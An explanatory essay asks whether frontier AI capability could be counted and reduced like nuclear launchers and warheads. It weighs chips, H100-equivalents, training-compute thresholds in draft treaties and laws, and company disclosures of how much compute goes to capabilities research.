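# Can frontier AI capability be counted and reduced in discrete units?

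## What arms control counted, and what there is to count in AI

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited nuclear arms by counting objects, usually missile launchers or warheads. They agreed how many each side could keep and, in later treaties, reduced the numbers on a fixed schedule. Governments that wanted to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way would also need something to count, and it is not obvious that a suitable object exists. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends on hardware in large buildings, computer files and know-how. A treaty would aim to limit what the models can do, which is different from all three.

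The question is whether two rival governments could identify something in AI, count how much of it each side has, and remove it unit by unit, with each removal reducing AI capability. The nuclear record is the natural starting point, though it is less tidy than the comparison with AI tends to suggest.

### Why launchers came first

The warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A missile carries one or more warheads to the target and is fired from a launcher, which can be an underground silo, a tube in a submarine or a heavy vehicle. Warheads are small and sit inside missiles or storage buildings, but a silo is a large concrete structure in open country, so a satellite can photograph it.

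Negotiators therefore counted launchers. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, explains that nobody could check the number of warheads without inspectors on the ground, and Moscow refused to admit them. Some American arms control specialists were arguing for limits on the numbers and kinds of launchers as early as 1965, some years before the first talks began, according to a declassified history released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that runs spy satellites.

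The first such agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The United States could have at most 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union 950. Each new tube above 656 for the United States, or above 740 for the Soviet Union, had to replace an older launcher. There were no inspectors, so each side would check the other by "national technical means", in practice satellites and other sensors working from outside the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal things.

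The totals were unequal. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, lists 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based missiles, and explains the gap as compensation for an American lead in accuracy, warhead numbers and missiles with several warheads. So even in 1972 the negotiators knew that launchers differed in value, and they allowed for this by bargaining over the totals.

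### When one missile came to carry ten warheads

That allowance did not hold for long. MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) technology lets a single missile release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, the agreement did not address warhead numbers and left both sides free to put MIRVs on their existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992), a list of the weapons under a later treaty, gives ten warheads each for the Soviet SS-18 and the American Peacekeeper and Poseidon missiles. A silo holding a one-warhead missile and a silo holding an SS-18 each counted as one launcher. The launcher count could therefore be accurate while the number of warheads grew, and according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries added 12,000 warheads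 over the following decade. *The SALT Process*, an essay critical of the talks, observed that a land-based launcher is only "a hole in the ground", and that SALT I did not limit the warheads that kill people.

The Pentagon history goes further, arguing that SALT made the competition worse. The agreements left MIRVs unrestricted and expressly permitted modernisation, so each side could pack more destructive power into the launchers it was allowed. That raised the reward for striking first, since one attacking warhead could destroy a missile carrying many. How far the choice of unit caused this is debatable. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), puts more weight on the Soviet build-up and on the American wish to be able to hit Soviet missiles in their silos. Krepon also rejects the excuse that MIRVs were too hard to monitor. A ban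 on flight-testing them would not have needed inspectors on the ground, as a senior advisory committee told the Nixon administration. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." Krepon does not believe him, and argues that everyone involved could foresee the result. On Krepon's account, the unit was poor partly because neither government wanted a better one.

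Officials in Washington also disagreed on what a better unit would be. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary during much of the SALT II negotiation, wanted rough equality in throw weight, the load a missile can lift, because a missile that lifts more can carry more or larger warheads. Kissinger's staff preferred to count launchers, MIRVed missiles and total warheads, which they thought Moscow would negotiate about. According to the OSD Historical Office, Schlesinger thought none of these measures addressed the source of the danger.

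### Counting rules

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, counted warheads without requiring anyone to look inside a missile. It used a counting rule, which sets how much each object counts against a treaty's limit. The US State Department's *START Treaty* assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile of an existing type, regardless of how many it actually carried: one for the Soviet SS-25, three for the American Minuteman III, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. A missile of a new type would count as the largest number of reentry vehicles (the shells that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) that the country had flight-tested on that type.

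For many new types the treaty also set a floor. With T as the missile's throw weight and w as the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, the attributed number could not be lower than

0.4 × T / w, rounded down.

For a hypothetical missile that can lift 4,000 kilograms and whose lightest reentry vehicle weighs 300 kilograms, the formula gives 5.3. The missile therefore counts as five warheads, even if it has only ever flown with one. This meant a country could not avoid having a large missile's extra capacity counted by testing it with a single warhead.

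Bombers had their own counting rules. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead. These rules allowed the treaty to set a timetable. Attributed warheads had to fall to 9,150 within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 7,950 within five and 6,000 within seven. Deployed missiles and bombers had to fall to 2,100, 1,900 and 1,600 by the same deadlines. People usually have this pattern in mind when they ask whether a country could reduce AI in steps.

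New START, signed in 2010, changed the counting rules again. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives its limits as 800 launchers and bombers, of which 700 could be deployed, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but it counted each deployed bomber as one warhead regardless of its load. A B-52 armed with cruise missiles therefore went from ten warheads to one with no change to the aircraft. The bomber rule could also overcount. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* reported an official American count of 1,538 in 2015, which included one warhead for every deployed bomber, although bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board.

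The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010) shows most clearly how much a count depends on the rule. It applies three sets of rules to practically the same two arsenals, as they stood in 2009 and 2010.

| Counting rule | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| START I: a fixed number for each type of missile and bomber | 5,916 | 3,897 |
| 2002 Moscow Treaty, as Washington read it: warheads loaded and ready for launch | 2,202 | 2,504 |
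| New START: warheads on deployed missiles, plus one per bomber | about 1,762 | about 1,741 |

The United States is well ahead under the first rule, Russia is ahead under the second, and they are level under the third. The Moscow Treaty did not define the warheads it limited, and Russia never accepted the American reading, so that treaty had no agreed count. A US government summary, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, describes the new warhead limit as 74% lower than the one in START I. But the table shows that counting the American arsenal of 2009 under New START's rules instead of START I's cuts the total by 70% without removing any warheads.

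No such limit is in force today. New START ended on 5 February 2026, judging by Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which marked six months without the treaty. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a new agreement that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and noted that the two countries had no limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no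 timetable. China has less reason than the others to accept a ceiling. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two.

### Five tests of a good unit

This history suggests five tests for anything a treaty might count. It should be possible to add the units together, the other side should be able to see them, their value should stay stable, their removal should be demonstrable, and they should be slow to replace. Launchers and warheads passed all five tests, but imperfectly.

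A numerical limit caps a total, which means little unless the things counted are roughly alike. Launchers were alike enough in 1972 but much less so ten years later. START I dealt with the differences by weighting each type and setting several limits at once. Besides launchers and warheads, it capped heavy missiles, warheads on mobile missiles, and total throw weight, the last at 3,600 metric tons a side. This made the treaty complicated but still workable. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the American and Soviet agreements could have intricate rules because they needed the consent of only two parties and regulated what countries built in peacetime, not how they fought.

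Silos were easy to see from satellites, but nearly everything else was hard to see. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* (1979), a magazine article hostile to the treaty then under negotiation, said that the Soviet Union had taken about 1,200 missiles out of their silos to make way for newer ones, and that satellite photographs did not show where the old missiles had gone. In 2010 the United States had 206 aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons and declared that it intended only 60 of them for nuclear missions, but satellite photographs cannot show how an aircraft is meant to be used. *Monitoring Nuclear Warheads*, a paper on how warheads in storage might be counted, notes that no arms control agreement had attempted to count them.

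MIRVs are the standard example of a unit whose military value changed while the limit on it stayed the same. Better guidance had a similar effect, since an accurate warhead could destroy a hardened silo that a less accurate one of the same yield would have left intact. A count of launchers would not have reflected either change, and a count of warheads would not have reflected better guidance.

To remove a launcher, a country could destroy it and show the wreckage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, START I required the destruction of launchers only, so both countries made most of their cuts in deployed warheads by moving them into storage. Conversely, a tally by the Arms Control Association (1998) lists 932 warheads in Ukraine, although Russia had already removed every warhead there. Under the counting rules, they stayed on the list along with the missiles and bombers they had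 once armed.

The last test, slowness of replacement, determines how much a reduction is worth if the agreement fails. Silos and submarines were slow to replace. START I counted a silo once its concrete was poured or a year after digging began, whichever came first, which gave the other side a long warning. Stored warheads were a weaker reduction because crews could fairly quickly put them back on missiles that had room for them. Specialists call this upload potential, and it was the reason START I deliberately counted more warheads than the missiles carried. It affects what arms controllers call breakout time, which is how long a party that leaves an agreement needs to regain what it gave up.

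Governments tolerated this partly because they had so many weapons. Fuller writes in *Verification on the Road to Zero* that verification had until then been "for practice", because the remaining arsenals were a powerful hedge against errors in the count. A few dozen hidden warheads matter little next to several thousand known ones, but they would matter a good deal if the permitted number were close to zero.

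### From chips to answers

Lamberth and Scharre observe that software's capabilities can't be seen from outside, so a weapon with advanced AI on board may look exactly like one without it. A government could also change the software after inspectors had left, in far less time than it takes to build a missile. Cold War treaties offer one way around this. Several restricted whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because size and range could be observed but the payload could not. For AI, the same approach would mean restricting the physical equipment, which is also the starting point for making a model.

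An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Specialised factories make the chips, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where fast connections let them work together on one task. Their work is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and their speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. An H100 can manage about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format commonly used for training. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, much as START I converted missiles into attributed warheads. Chips, counted singly or in H100-equivalents, are the earliest candidate for a treaty's unit.

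A company then uses its chips to train a model. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which hold nothing useful at the start. In the first stage, pretraining, a program shows the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

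Training compute is the total number of operations that all this takes. It can be worked out from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute, the second candidate, can also be estimated from the model. A common rule of thumb, for pretraining a model that uses all its weights on every token, is six operations per weight per token. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, which is again 3 × 10^25. Having two ways to estimate the figure helps anyone who wants to check a declaration. Some proposed treaties would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. But the capability that a given number of FLOP produces changes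 with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute.

Training produces a computer file containing the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and can also train it further for their own purposes at a small fraction of the original cost. Such files do leak. Lamberth and Scharre cite LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked onto an internet forum although its developer, Meta, had tried to restrict access. A treaty might count the sets of weights above some level of capability, or the places and organisations that hold them.

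Inference is running a trained model to get answers or work from it. The operator loads the weights onto one or more chips, a user sends a request, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. By the companion rule of thumb, this takes two operations per weight per token, so the example model needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. That is very little compared with the compute used in training, but after 30 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did. An operator can also load the same weights many times and run thousands of copies at once, on different tasks or on parts of the same one. The running copies and the compute they use are therefore two more things to count.

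The same chips can train a new model, run experiments for researchers, serve customers or test for safety, and a company may divide its data centres among all four in a single month. The share that goes to each use is its compute allocation. A treaty could limit one of these shares without limiting the others. It would then be counting a use, as arms control did with the American bombers that had no nuclear mission.

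The remaining candidate is the finished model's measured performance, regardless of how it was made. Developers and outside researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of those scores into one number. A treaty could in principle set its limit in points on such an index.

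## The case for counting chips and training compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to a model. The case for controlling hardware begins with the fact that a chip can only be in one place at a time, whereas anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it and pass it on without losing it.

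"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, agree on these properties but disagree about which policies would be wise. Most later proposals start from the same list. Compute is detectable because a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because operators can measure and report it. Finally, very few firms make the chips.

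*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how few companies the production of advanced AI chips depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-speed memory. Inspectors could therefore record chips as they leave a small number of factories.

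Chips do well on four of the five tests drawn from the nuclear record. Governments can see large collections of them, add them up after some conversion, and watch them being destroyed, and a country without access to the chip supply chain would need years to replace them. Chips do poorly on the fifth test, stable value, because algorithms keep improving. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and also that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute. They would leave small-scale computing alone and look for other ways to deal with such models.

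*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest attempt to turn the argument into treaty language. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction. The paper contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. A treaty has to define its units, so the draft also shows where counting chips becomes difficult.

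### Making different chips add up

A treaty that only counted chips would repeat the mistake of counting launchers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that collects figures on AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

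H100-equivalents allow for this. The formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100).

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI calls this measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on manufacturers' specified speeds, which can differ from real performance.

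Even a chip's rated speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. The H100's speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or more exactly 989 trillion operations a second, is for 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, its speed is 1,979 trillion, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses. Scher and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits, as American export controls do. The H100 then gets almost the same score in either format, because 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 are almost equal.

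For training runs, the draft counts the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, and a developer can't lower its count by switching to lower-precision numbers. START I's minimum warhead numbers for large missiles had a similar purpose.

Memory complicates the sum because a chip running a model must keep fetching weights from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. According to Epoch AI, the H200, an update of the H100, has similar specifications but holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The draft agreement therefore applies its 16-chip limit to memory as well as speed, capping memory at 1,280 gigabytes. Ten H200s would exceed that cap, although by speed they count as only about ten H100s.

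Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so a thousand chips with fast cables between them are far more useful for training than a thousand in separate offices. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, a speed that hardly any internet connection outside a data centre reaches.

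These choices change the totals considerably. Li (2026) introduced an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Using that index, Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Measured in 8-bit operations, it had grown 2.6-fold. Each government would have reason to prefer the measure under which its own chips count for less. The warhead totals of the United States and Russia similarly depended on the counting rule. Negotiators would also need a long table of conversion factors and someone to keep it up to date. Epoch AI already keeps data on more than 180 types of AI processor.

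### Counting from the outside

No public register of AI chips exists, but researchers have made a rough count without access to factories or data centres. For Nvidia, the largest seller, they divide revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter ($102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025), and its comments to investors indicate how sales split between chip types. Epoch AI estimates an average price for each type from press reports and analysts' figures.

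In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted both, so his figure equals 3 million packages. Epoch AI's estimates, which count each package as one chip, were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, but the errors largely cancelled out, giving a total of 6.84 million against Huang's 7 million. Because chips can be counted in either way, a treaty would have to define what one chip is.

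The evidence on other companies is thinner. Epoch AI estimates Google's numbers from its supplier's accounts and is least sure about Amazon's. For most of its estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end.

Even so, the overall picture is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced the database, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million. Customs records give a breakdown by country, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%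 in China, including chips made there.

Outsiders can also estimate a single company's chip holdings. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts these figures to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Governments would have serial numbers, factory records and inspectors, so an official count should be much better than this, although hidden chips would remain a problem. The count would also need frequent updating. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a treaty set its ceiling as a share of existing stocks, the date on which those stocks were measured could matter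 as much as the percentage.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues use two units, one for training and one for chips. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The draft allows exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

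The rules on chips would apply to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find such clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private ownership, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

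The figure of 16 comes from the same multiplication as the earlier estimate of training compute: chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice) × seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days and two years. Either way, people with a small unregistered cluster could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, so a treaty would have to specify the number format and utilisation before anyone could convert a chip count into FLOP.

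Many existing models used more training compute than the ban would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, which is 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above their limit at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. Their draft would therefore require new training runs to be smaller than some past ones, whereas a freeze would only stop them from growing. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

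The agreement differs from the warship case because nobody has to scrap a model. Companies may keep running the models they have, including existing versions of ChatGPT, and may train them further, up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. This is partly because many developers have published their weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, while a large amount of further training needs chips that inspectors can monitor. The agreement would reduce the scale of the next training run and leave the capability already in use roughly unchanged.

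The draft calls for counting chips mainly to control training, and does not require countries to give them up. Factories could continue to make chips under supervision, although the United States and China could jointly cap annual production. Scher and colleagues considered having existing chips destroyed, which would lengthen breakout time, but did not think this was clearly worth losing everything the chips are useful for.

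They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they object that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance. This is probably the best argument for compute as a unit, because a limit on compute can stop a dangerous model before it exists, while a test can only be run on a trained model.

### Where the limits lie

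Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical limits in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap. Two laws also set thresholds in training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. Both laws give developers of models above the threshold extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but neither bans anything at its threshold.

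| Proposal or law | Training banned above (FLOP) | Approval, monitoring or extra duties above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Computing speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
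| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| EU AI Act | – | 10^25 | – | – |
| California | – | 10^26 | – | – |

A cap on speed effectively limits how many chips can work together. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, Miotti's cap corresponds to 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's to 100,000. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Miotti's cap would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's about nine and a half months. The speed cap gives some protection against false declarations, since a developer who lied about a training run would still have to wait for it to finish.

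The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low threshold partly to allow for better algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, so the fixed thresholds in existing laws cover more and more models. One group of researchers has recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. Legislators who want to cover only the leading models will tend to raise the threshold over time, but a treaty meant to hold capability down would have to lower it.

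The laws at least show that officials can administer a compute threshold. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs and also covered computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under all these rules, governments rely on the companies' own figures. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

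Some of what a check would need already exists. Cloud companies record chip-hours to bill their customers, and anyone can estimate FLOP from chip-hours. The H100 also contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

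Until then, chips are easier to verify than training runs, but a limit on chips is a poor substitute for a limit on training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and all the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done it in under three minutes. A country would need a full year for a run of 10^24 FLOP only if it kept no more than about 80 H100s. Under the looser ban of 10^27 FLOP, it could keep about 80,000, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. No government is likely to accept a limit of 80, and a limit of 80,000 would be a very deep cut. Any country that keeps more chips than the ban implies can break the training limit within a year, so the other side would have to know what the chips are doing.

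## The case for counting how compute is used

A rival government would worry more about chips that train a more capable model than about chips that answer customers' questions. It might therefore try to limit the share of chip time that goes to making AI more capable, without removing any chips.

This idea gained support in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research (broadly, slowing it down). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replied in August that pacing could mean many policies. It proposed that when automated research passed a set danger threshold, companies should move compute and staff from the riskiest work to serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. Most of the detailed proposals come from the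 AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it.

### Why research compute

AI companies also run many smaller experiments to find better methods, and a limit on large training runs would not restrict these experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the better methods would then pile up unused. China or others might steal them in the meantime, and progress could jump once a government approved the next large run. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), although Lifland thinks this figure is a little too low.

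A cap on all research compute would cover the experiments too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple theoretical argument that such a cap would work. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Compute and time horizon have both grown at constant rates. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizon. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about experiments is contestable, and it excludes the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips.

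Past innovations give less support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which suggests that a compute cap would increasingly restrict innovations that take a lot of compute to develop. But Barnett is sceptical about relying on compute caps alone.

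### A company's compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme called verified compute allocation disclosures. Each company would begin by logging everything that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the compute used in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would include the code and data, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer traffic, it would show which model ran, how many tokens the model handled and whether the company later trained on the text. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep one.

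The company would then convert its GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-hours. Running 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for a day would count as about 55,000 H100-hours. AI tools and human reviewers would separate the work that makes AI more capable from everything else. Dean and Larsen call this work capabilities research, and it includes experimenting on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using existing models to help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because machines were down, in reserve or not yet in service.

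The company would publish the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion rates and an estimate of its error. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to face real liability for false reports. They suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California's 2025 law requires, then moving them into financial statements as soon as possible.

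They illustrate the accounts with an invented company, before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

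Customer traffic that the company later trains on counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. The company keeps all its chips, and its customers get about two and a half times as much compute as before.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In such an explosion, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Any such estimate depends heavily on how much research slows with less compute, which is uncertain. Dean and Larsen wrote the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They argue that governments should use the time to set up something more durable, such as the international agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues.

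A cap of this kind limits a proportion, so the permitted amount of research compute rises whenever the company buys more chips. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A company that kept growing at that rate would regain its original research compute in about 13 months without breaking the cap. If its fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, like worldwide chip sales, this would take about 19 months. To hold research compute constant at that slower growth rate, a treaty would have to lower the cap from 15% to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two.

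A uniform percentage cap would also preserve the relative gap between countries. Based on the country shares given earlier, a 15% cap on both the United States and China would leave American researchers with roughly seven times as much compute as Chinese researchers. China would probably object, much as the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the totals in SALT I.

### What counts as capabilities research

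In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three conditions for a workable definition. Restricting the compute used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress, and it should still do so when companies rearrange or relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also largely agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that would meet all three conditions counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity.

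Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower approach because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because access for outside customers would spread both power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than fail to count real capabilities research. They consider activities that use very little compute negligible.

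Some common workloads are hard to classify. When a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the conversation, the same chip time has served the customer and improved the next model. Dean and Larsen count that time as capabilities compute, even if the company trains only on a paraphrase of the conversation.

A company's own staff also use its models as coding agents. An agent might repair the payroll software and then write code for a training experiment, using the same model on the same chips. Only the second task is capabilities research, and an auditor would need records to tell the two apart. The log would therefore link each internal use of a model to any AI research jobs it launched.

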